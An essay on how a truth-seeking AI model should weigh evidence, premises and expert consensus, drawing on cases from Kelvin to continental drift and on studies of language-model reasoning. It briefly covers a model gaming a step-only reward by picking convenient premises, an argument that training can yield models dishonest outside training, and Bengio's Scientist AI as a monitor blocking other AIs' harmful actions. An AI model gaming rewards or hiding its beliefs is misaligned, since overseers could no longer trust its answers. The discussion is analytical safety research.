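T is the starting temperature, measured from a surface at 0 °C. G is the gradient, the rise in temperature with each metre of depth, and κ is the diffusivity, which measures how fast heat spreads through rock. The same three geophysicists convert Kelvin's inputs to modern units in GSA Today (2007), a magazine of the Geological Society of America:

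- T was about 3,900 °C, based on experiments with melting rock.
- G was about 0.0365 °C per metre, a rough average of measurements in several parts of the world.
- κ was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, measured in the laboratory.

Dividing T by G gives about 107,000 metres, and squaring this gives 1.14 × 10¹⁰. Dividing that by π × κ, which is 3.77 × 10⁻⁶, gives about 3.03 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 96 million years.

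Kelvin's *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) gives the Earth's age as 98 million years for this starting temperature, with a range of 20 to 400 million to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. *On the Age of the World* (1895) reports that he had since reduced his estimate to about 24 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin's range for the Earth's age allowed for errors in his numbers but not in his model of the Earth. *Earth Cooling*, a course handout (del Rosario, 2019), recalculates the age with the inputs changed by 20%, and the result is still far from the true figure. Several inputs would all have to be wrong by about a factor of three to reach it.

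John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the flaw in 1894. He failed to persuade Kelvin in private and published his criticism the next year. Perry wrote that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he examined the assumptions. If the interior could flow, hot material would keep rising from below by convection. The cooled layer would then stop thickening, and the gradient near the surface would stay steep for much longer. With a solid lid 50 km thick over a well-stirred interior, the measured gradients are consistent with any age up to two or three billion years.

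Kelvin's reply appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. He took Perry's case to rest mainly on a different suggestion, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, and said that suggestion was groundless. He had long rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed the Earth was as rigid as steel. Perry thought rock might be rigid over short times but flow over millions of years. He alluded to one of Kelvin's favourite demonstrations, in which bullets placed on a layer of hard cobbler's wax sank through it within a year.

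England and colleagues show that accounting for radioactive heat would have barely changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, though many people believe the discovery of this heat refuted him. In 100 million years, conduction can carry heat to the surface only from the outer 100 km or so, and most of the Earth's radioactive heat comes from deeper down. With modern measurements, Kelvin's method gives an age between 24 and 96 million years, and adding radioactive heat raises the upper figure only to about 103 million. Radioactivity did give scientists a way to date rocks, which established that the Earth was old, but it was Perry who explained why Kelvin's answer was too low. England and colleagues think Perry's explanation could also have made continental drift easier to accept.

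Kelvin was also confident in his age for the Earth because it agreed well with his calculation for the Sun. He had calculated that the Sun could have shone for no more than about 100 million years on the energy released when gravity pulled it together. But the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, so the two results agreed by chance, each resting on a different false premise.

Many geologists who opposed Kelvin had assumed that the Earth's age was unlimited, and according to American Scientist, their later estimates were often as wrong as his or worse. But his challenge forced them to start estimating the age numerically.

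### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Doctors in the 1980s had a plausible argument for giving drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the patient with frequent extra beats, which can turn into a fatal irregular rhythm. These drugs suppress the extra beats, so they should prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers gave flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the drugs had raised the risk of death by a factor of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* explains that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal rhythm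 disturbances. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended early in 1992, also because of extra deaths. The argument had depended on the rarely stated premise that the drugs would do nothing else important to a damaged heart.

Philosophers often cite CAST to show that statistical evidence should outrank reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an objection from the philosopher Holman, who thinks the case instead shows how much drug companies' financial interests had biased research. The objection has some force because safety data had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. Reasoning about mechanisms could have led to the opposite conclusion if researchers had given those data more weight.

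A deduction can be bad even when it starts from a sound trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended one such trial's result, without direct evidence, to people with quite different heart conditions, such as stable coronary artery disease.

### Long arguments and missing alternatives

Each of these mistakes involved a premise that seemed too obvious to test. Long arguments also have a problem that doesn't depend on any single premise. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten steps of an argument are right is

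0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a step is wrong, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would no longer be a good reason to believe it. For the whole argument to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

A reasoner who checks each step and catches four out of five mistakes reduces the error rate from 5% to 1% per step, which raises the reliability of a ten-step argument to about 90%. But checking the steps doesn't catch a false premise. Kelvin's mistake was in a premise, so Perry was right not to look for it in the arithmetic.

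The philosopher Kyle Stanford describes another difficulty in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true one. Stanford argues, largely from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well and were later accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

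Kelvin's 1862 paper illustrates the problem well because he considered rival explanations with some care. One was that chemical reactions heated the Earth from within, but he thought it extremely improbable that these reactions would occur everywhere underground.

The mathematician Poisson had suggested that the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin calculated that if this had happened between 1,250 and 5,000 years ago, the region must have been 25 to 50 °F warmer than the Earth's surface is now, which is inconsistent with human history. If it had happened more than 20,000 years ago, the region must have been more than 100 °F warmer, which would have killed all plants and animals.

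He also argued against a liquid interior beneath a thin crust, which left a solid body that simply cools. He doesn't seem to have considered rock that is rigid enough to resist the tides but flows over millions of years.

Critics of Stanford reply that science today has far more researchers, who explore the alternatives much more thoroughly. This reply is fair for well-studied subjects but weaker for subjects where few people have worked for long.

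A model can partly protect itself by reserving some probability for theories nobody has thought of. Suppose it gives one theory 40%, that theory's known rivals a combined 40%, and unknown theories 20%. If it then rules out all the known rivals, the theory's probability rises to 40/60, or about 67%. Without the reserve, it would rise to 100%. Choosing the size of the reserve is hard because the model can't examine theories nobody has thought of.

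### Does longer reasoning make models more accurate?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can make them reason for longer. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but the evidence on factual questions is more mixed.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them search for the answers. For most of the models, reasoning for longer didn't reliably improve accuracy. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much, its accuracy stayed about the same.

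Several models also gave more false answers when they reasoned for longer. On one set of short questions, the share that GPT-5 mini answered falsely rose by over 15 percentage points when its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 3,300. Most of the models' new false answers were to questions they had declined when they reasoned less. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the figure was 95% on this set.

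In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour. It declined to answer after little reasoning, but with more reasoning it suggested the year was "maybe" 2005, invented supporting details, became fairly sure, and wrongly answered 2005. Longer reasoning also made the model settle on errors earlier, with the eventual wrong answer first appearing 17% of the way through its reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. This looks much like the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured.

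Zhao and colleagues explain the limited gains with a result from information theory. Reasoning can't add information about the answer that is missing from both the model and the question. If a model never learned someone's birthday, it can only guess, however long it reasons. But a mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so further reasoning can find the answer.

Searching adds information. On questions about hard-to-find facts, longer reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

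Reasoning can still help a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't recall directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally contained it. By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

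These gains seem to come from extra computation and recall rather than deduction. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on short factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the model didn't reason, so the extra computation helped even when the text contained no reasoning. Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. When the model invented those facts, its final answer was more likely to be false. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that multi-step questions benefited more than simple ones.

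The studies disagree less than they seem to. Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues mainly compared some reasoning with none, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared longer reasoning with shorter. Zhao and colleagues also accept that some reasoning can be better than none. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't reason at their best by default when recalling facts, but that reinforcement learning on factual questions can teach them to reason better.

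### What a reward for first-principles reasoning would favour

If a developer rewards a model for deriving its answers from basic premises, but the grader checks only the steps, the model could justify almost any conclusion by choosing suitable premises. For example, LatGPT could argue validly from premises that were standard physics in 1543 that the Earth is at rest, because all heavy matter comes to rest at the centre of the universe and the Earth consists of heavy matter.

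Training on this reward would favour premises that sound basic and lead quickly to a definite answer. It would also favour short arguments, because each extra step could lower the reward. The model would lose no reward by ignoring evidence against a premise. If the grader gave extra credit for independence from expert opinion, the model could earn it by disagreeing with experts even when they were right.

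Lean avoids these problems because the checks set both the statement to prove and the axioms allowed. Developers can do the same wherever the premises are settled in advance, such as when a model must prove that a program meets a precise specification.

For other questions, developers could penalise invalid steps and require the model to list its premises, including any it would normally leave unstated. This would make its arguments easier to criticise, but the reward would also need to score the premises. A grader who marked only the steps would have given Kelvin and Perry equal scores, because both calculated correctly from their assumptions. Choosing between them required evidence about how rock behaves over millions of years.

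## How should a truth-seeking model weigh evidence?

To choose between premises like Kelvin's and Perry's, a model must work out how much each piece of evidence should change its confidence, which it can calculate with Bayes' rule.

### One report on ten web pages

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. (A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4.)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

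Suppose a user asks a model whether a government minister has resigned. Before searching, the model gives this a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. It then finds the story on a gossip site. If the site is three times as likely to run the story when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 99, or about 3%.

Next, the model finds nine more pages with the same story. If it treats all ten as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 for each page, or by 59,049 in total, and ends up 99.8% sure. But if the other nine sites automatically copy whatever the first one runs, their pages would have appeared whether or not the minister had resigned. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a resignation should stay at about 3%.

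Copies are common in real news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies they examined were news agency stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared among papers with the same owner.

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two reporters might interview the same witness, so both repeat his mistakes, but each also makes a few of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such reports are worth in an artificial case where each report is right 65% of the time. If a claim starts at 50% and three reports from one source all support it, their figures imply the following:

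| Correlation between the reports' errors | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 65% |

With a correlation of only 0.3, the second and third reports together add less than one independent report would.

### Starting points and shared blame

Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting probability. Someone who gave the minister's resignation a 50% chance would reach 75% after reading the gossip site, while the model that started at 1% reached only 3%. More evidence brings their estimates closer together. If the ten pages really had been independent, the model would have passed 50% at the fifth page. It would have needed thirteen pages if it had started at one in a million, and no number of pages would have moved it from zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

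A language model's starting probabilities come from training and can be poor. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested models on biased coins and found that the models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that their errors came mostly from poor starting probabilities. More flips can correct a poor starting probability for a coin, but a disputed question in philosophy offers few observations that could do the same.

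It can also be hard to know what a theory predicts. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore proves only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all knowledge, arguing that we can keep any belief, whatever we observe, if we change enough of our other beliefs.

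Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was affecting its orbit, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them proposed another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

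When a prediction fails, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to lower our confidence in each assumption behind it. The result depends on how confident we were in each assumption beforehand, which mattered a great deal for Copernicus.

### When good weighing favours the wrong side

In 1543, Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the standard Earth-centred system, which came from the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. But it explained some facts better. If the Earth moves, Mars should seem to go backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it, and Mercury and Venus should never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy's followers could reproduce both facts only by choosing the right sizes and speeds for the circles in their model.

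However, nobody could feel the Earth moving, and the physics of the time could not explain why. A moving Earth should also produce a yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions, called stellar parallax, but nobody could see one.

Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 40% chance that the Earth moves, and is 90% sure that the stars are near enough for him to see them shift if it does. He looks and sees no shift. This rules out a moving Earth with near stars, which he had given a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The remaining possibilities are a moving Earth with distant stars (0.04) and a stationary Earth (0.6), so the probability that the Earth moves is now 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. If he had been only 50% sure that the stars were near, it would be 25%.

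Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, had a good reason to doubt that the stars were so distant. To the naked eye, bright stars seem to have a width. This is an optical effect, but Brahe took it to be real and put it at about an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) for a star of middling brightness. If the stars showed no visible shift as the Earth moved, the Earth's orbit would look narrower than an arcminute from such a star. The star would therefore have to be wider than the Earth's orbit, which seemed absurd.

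In 1588 Tycho published his own system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. The Sun, Earth and planets move relative to one another just as they do in Copernicus's system, so the two systems predict the same planetary positions, but Tycho's predicts no stellar parallax. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This refuted Ptolemy's system but did not favor Copernicus's over Tycho's, because both predicted the phases.

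A careful astronomer in 1590 could reasonably have preferred Tycho's system. The balance of evidence later shifted because Kepler's elliptical orbits (1609) predicted planetary positions much more accurately and Newton's physics (1687) explained those orbits. By the time Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni in 1838, few astronomers still doubted that the Earth moved. The star shifts by less than 0.6 arcseconds over the year, about a hundred times less than Tycho could have detected.

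A model that weighed the evidence of 1590 perfectly might therefore have given the wrong answer about whether the Earth orbits the Sun. It would still have needed to assign Copernicus's theory a non-negligible probability, so that later evidence could raise it.

### The cost of not pooling evidence

People can also go wrong by failing to put the available evidence together. From the 1956 edition of his popular childcare book until 1985, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to lay babies face down to sleep. The paper *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, which retells this history as a warning about medical advice based on weak evidence, reports that doctors thought babies on their fronts were less likely to choke on vomit, cried less, and had less flattening of the head.

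Sleeping face down makes sudden infant death much more likely. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* cites studies from Europe and the United States in which the odds were 2.3 to 13.1 times as high as for babies on their backs. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) links the later advice to lay babies on their backs with a sharp fall in these deaths in the late 1990s.

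Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) found in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* that a systematic review of the studies published by 1970 would have shown that babies who slept on their fronts had significantly higher odds of sudden infant death, about three times those of babies who slept on their backs. They estimated that such a review might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

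Several small studies can add up to strong evidence even when each is inconclusive. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a sleeping position is dangerous, and five independent studies each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of danger. One study raises the chance to 18%, and all five raise it to 78%. A doctor who reads each study, finds it inconclusive and forgets it will stay at 10%. The studies would count for less if they shared a flaw, such as failing to account for parents' smoking, because their errors would be correlated.

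### What persuades a language model

A model that searches the web has to choose between documents that disagree. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes an early test of how models choose. The researchers gave models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and two passages from real web pages, one supporting each answer. They counted how often the models' answers matched each passage, then edited some of the passages and counted again.

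Wan and colleagues found that language models sided with a passage considerably more often when it began with a line stating that it was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference or slightly reduced how often models sided with it. The researchers saw this as a failure to share human standards of credibility. But a language model had added the references, so they weren't new evidence, and ignoring them seems defensible. Being swayed by a line that only repeats the question is harder to defend.

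*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant text also tended to lower models' confidence in their answers, although such text should have a likelihood ratio of 1.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) later tested the effect of sources by giving 13 open models conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favoured claims from government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this order. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

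A model may recognise the better source and still not rely on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested models with two sources that disagreed about which of two things was true. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight, no better than chance. Other things being equal, a model should side with the first source, and should change sides if the researchers swap the two records. GPT-6 Sol did this every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no overall effect on its choices. For two other Qwen models of this size, adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of a swap by 39 and 47 percentage points.

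Models also differ in how they treat copies. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people and measured how often each model accepted them:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
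| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fully followed the note when the reports were identical copies. When the reports were worded differently and a note described them as rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims. Rewording is also an easy way to hide copying. A standard copy-detection program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had rewritten.

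When Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was and how strongly the reports' errors were correlated, the best current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the reports almost exactly the weight that Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, counted three copies of one report as nearly three separate reports.

Telling a model to count each source only once can make its probability estimates less accurate. When the reports from each source had independent errors, this instruction made the two strongest models discard useful evidence and raised their expected Brier scores by 0.044.

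On the open web, nobody tells a model how errors in different reports are correlated, so it has to investigate where each report came from. It also has to consider whether a source shares the model's own mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's errors more often when they already considered those wrong answers plausible. This could contribute to the entrenchment that the Martingale Score measures.

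### Imitating an ideal updater

Models can also learn from examples how to update their beliefs better. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated travel service. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of 624 simulated users had fixed preferences, which the model could infer only from the user's choices.

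For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that updates its beliefs ideally. It first treated all 624 sets of preferences as equally probable, then applied Bayes' rule after each choice. After five rounds, it picked the right flight 81% of the time. Untrained models did much worse, and most improved little after the first round. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

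The researchers then trained three small models in two ways. One version of each model imitated an assistant that always knew the right flight. The other imitated the ideal updater, which was often wrong in the early rounds. This table gives the final accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order:

| Task | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the ideal updater's guesses |
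|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37%, 38%, 37% | 61%, 62%, 53% | 76%, 75%, 68% |
| Hotels | 37%, 41%, 36% | 53%, 56%, 48% | 66%, 65%, 59% |
| Web shopping | 54%, 59%, 43% | 61%, 63%, 66% | 73%, 70%, 69% |

Training used only flights, so the other two rows show that the skill transferred. The web shopping task used descriptions of real products, and nobody had an ideal updater for it.

The ideal updater makes mistakes but is a better teacher than one that is always right, probably because the right answer can depend on information the model doesn't have. Suppose the user's first choice was both the cheapest and the fastest flight. Nobody could tell from this whether the user cares about price or speed, but the right answer in the next round may depend on which. A model that imitates right answers learns to commit to an answer without evidence, while the ideal updater bases its guesses only on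 evidence the model has also seen.

The researchers also tested the models on 500 real people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. The models trained on the updater's guesses did better with these people than the updater itself, which was ideal only for users who behaved as it assumed.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internals of the trained Gemma models. The model trained on the updater's guesses agreed with the updater 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. They then altered the internal activity that seemed to represent the user's preferences. The first model's recommendations responded as Bayes' rule requires with 77% accuracy, compared with 52% for the second model, which is close to chance. The first model was still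 not a complete Bayesian reasoner, and most of its remaining errors seemed to come from inaccurate beliefs about the user.

An ideal updater is possible here because the researchers could list every kind of user and calculate what each would choose. Nobody can list every possible theory of consciousness, or work out how probable our observations would be under each one. Training on flights might still improve a model's habits on such questions, but these experiments did not test that.

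### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to train AI to weigh evidence on every subject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. It could help with research. It could also estimate the probability that another AI system's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

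Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how training would work:

1. Software rewrites ordinary text as statements about who claimed what. "The Earth stands still" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth stands still". Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts.
2. The model looks for explanations of these statements. For each claim, it must consider the explanation that the claim is true, alongside others, such as that the author copied it.
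3. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards those that Bayes' rule would give, based on all the data and a set of starting probabilities.

In principle, this would solve the problem of the ten web pages, because one report and nine copies would be a good explanation for them. It would also stop a model like LatGPT from treating its church texts as facts. If a user asked whether the Earth moves, the model would give the probability that it does instead of predicting what people would say.

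Training would never reward the model for what happens after it answers, so it would have no incentive to please anyone. Bengio and colleagues use this in a safety proof. They compare models that have the same training loss, and bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

probability ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of models that are dangerous at any level of loss, before training favours some models over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards such errors. Both claims rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

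The 2026 paper makes the proposal much more precise and lists what the rewriting software must achieve, but it doesn't present a finished algorithm or a working system. Its accuracy results apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and it relies on wide safety margins and refusals to answer when the approximation is poor.

One objection is that training may not favour truth as the explanation for why people make a claim. Outside science and mathematics, almost all the data would consist of claims, and people learning a belief from each other can explain why they share it as well as the belief being true can. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour truth because one fact can explain many claims in different contexts, though they accept that this needs testing. Krestnikov's experiments give some reason for doubt, since his small models mostly failed to favour the truth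 over a consistent falsehood. But his training text didn't separate claims from facts, so the result may not apply to training that does.

The starting probabilities are another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen these probabilities or the data to steer the answers. They also measure safety against the best estimate the data allow, which may be wrong. For example, an ideal Scientist AI with only the evidence of 1590 could have preferred Tycho's system, in which the Sun orbits the Earth.

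A model might also learn to give accurate answers in training without reporting its beliefs in other situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that rewarding true answers can produce an agent that is dishonest when situations differ from those in training. Bengio and colleagues reply that their model would have to put its explanations into words, and that training would penalise explanations whose probabilities didn't support the conclusion. They concede that this would not expose beliefs the model cannot express in language.

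A model that explains a fixed set of data doesn't collect new evidence. Bengio and colleagues would leave tasks that require initiative to a separate program, whose actions the model would check for harm. That program would need its own way of deciding which questions to investigate and which evidence to collect.

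## When should a truth-seeking model follow expert consensus?

On most subjects, people with more knowledge and time than any one inquirer have already weighed the evidence. When asked whether a vaccine is safe, a model could read the trials itself or adopt the view most immunologists hold. The second method, consensus tracking, is quick and usually right, but it repeats the experts' mistakes. In 1940, it would have led a model to say that the continents had never moved, because most geologists then rejected continental drift.

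### Why agreement is evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose several people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100%.

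The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Copying can make a majority much less accurate. Suppose 30 of the 101 voters copy one colleague, so that 31 votes are always the same. If the colleague is right, the majority is almost certainly right. If the colleague is wrong, at least 51 of the other 70 voters must be right to outvote the group, which happens about 2% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 61%, hardly better than one voter's.

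Experts who never copy one another may still share evidence. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the jury theorem's two premises, competence and independence, are in tension. Suppose the available evidence supports the right answer on 80% of questions, and experts are right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20% the evidence misleads, and experts are right only 20% of the time. Each expert is right on 60% of questions overall, but the majority of a very large group is right on only about 80%, because adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading questions. In 1590, for example, a majority of a thousand careful astronomers would have been more likely to endorse a motionless Earth than a majority of ten.

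### Choosing between experts

A person who can't judge a dispute directly may still be able to judge the people in it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe, and considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
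- what third parties who can assess expertise think of them, for instance through degrees and prizes
- any interests or biases that could explain their opinions
- their track records

Goldman rates track records highly because outsiders can often check claims that only experts could have made. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens that day. He is more cautious about relying on the number of people who agree. If a guru's followers accept whatever he teaches, they would agree with him whether or not he was right, so their agreement is no additional evidence that he is.

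*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) objects that such tests won't reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. The objection is strong when someone is trying to deceive, since an industry can pay for credentials and friendly experts. Goldman's first test is more useful to a language model than to most people, because the model can read thousands of papers and follow much of the argument, though it can also find a bad argument convincing.

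The philosopher Boaz Miller evaluates the agreement among experts rather than the individual expert. Scientists may agree because they know something, or because they share a bias or a common enemy. He argues that we should infer knowledge only when it best explains the agreement, and gives three conditions for this. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, since otherwise they may only appear to agree. Several different lines of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. Finally, the experts must be socially diverse, which makes a shared bias a less likely explanation.

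The historian Naomi Oreskes makes a similar case in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She argues that science deserves trust because scientists examine the world closely and then criticise one another's claims, not because they follow one special method or are unusually objective. In her view, a claim that survives criticism from people with different backgrounds has passed a hard test. By this reasoning, a community that excludes its likely critics deserves less trust.

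### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations and fossils match across the Atlantic. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that seems unlikely to have crossed an ocean, have been found only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers left marks in places that are now hot, such as India.

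Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. That explanation also had a serious problem, because continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor.

Physicists objected mainly to the mechanism. Wegener had suggested that the tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, and Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak to push them through solid ocean floor. Wegener also relied on faulty surveys that showed Greenland moving west by more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is around two centimetres.

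In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes suggested that slow convection in the rock beneath the continents could carry them along. This was the kind of flow Perry had proposed in arguing against Kelvin, but Holmes couldn't show that it occurred.

The evidence that settled the debate over continental drift came from the sea floor. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Cooling lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews therefore reasoned in 1963 that spreading should leave magnetic stripes parallel to each ridge. By 1966 surveys had found stripes that matched closely on both sides of a ridge. Within a few years most geologists accepted that the continents move, carried on plates that include the ocean floor.

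Most experts had therefore been wrong for about half a century. Their best objection, that the proposed forces couldn't move continents, was sound, but they wrongly inferred that nothing could. This is another example of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. Experts also agreed less than it seemed. Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa supported drift throughout, and physicists and field geologists were judging different evidence by different standards. A model that applied Miller's conditions in 1930 could have noticed this and given drift a probability of perhaps 30%, but it would have had no good reason to say that drift was true.

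### Ulcers and Lysenko

In the early 1980s most doctors thought that excess acid, often brought on by stress, caused stomach ulcers, and that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach for long. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, kept finding a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in patients with ulcers and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. They reported this in 1983. The next year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, but not an ulcer.

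The scepticism he met was understandable, because bacteria might prefer stomachs that are already damaged. A 1988 trial by Marshall and colleagues addressed this possibility. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, 84% relapsed within a year if the bacteria persisted, compared with 21% if treatment had cleared them. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria. The consensus took about a decade to change as trials came in, which is roughly how a community that follows evidence should behave. In the meantime, many patients took acid-suppressing drugs for years.

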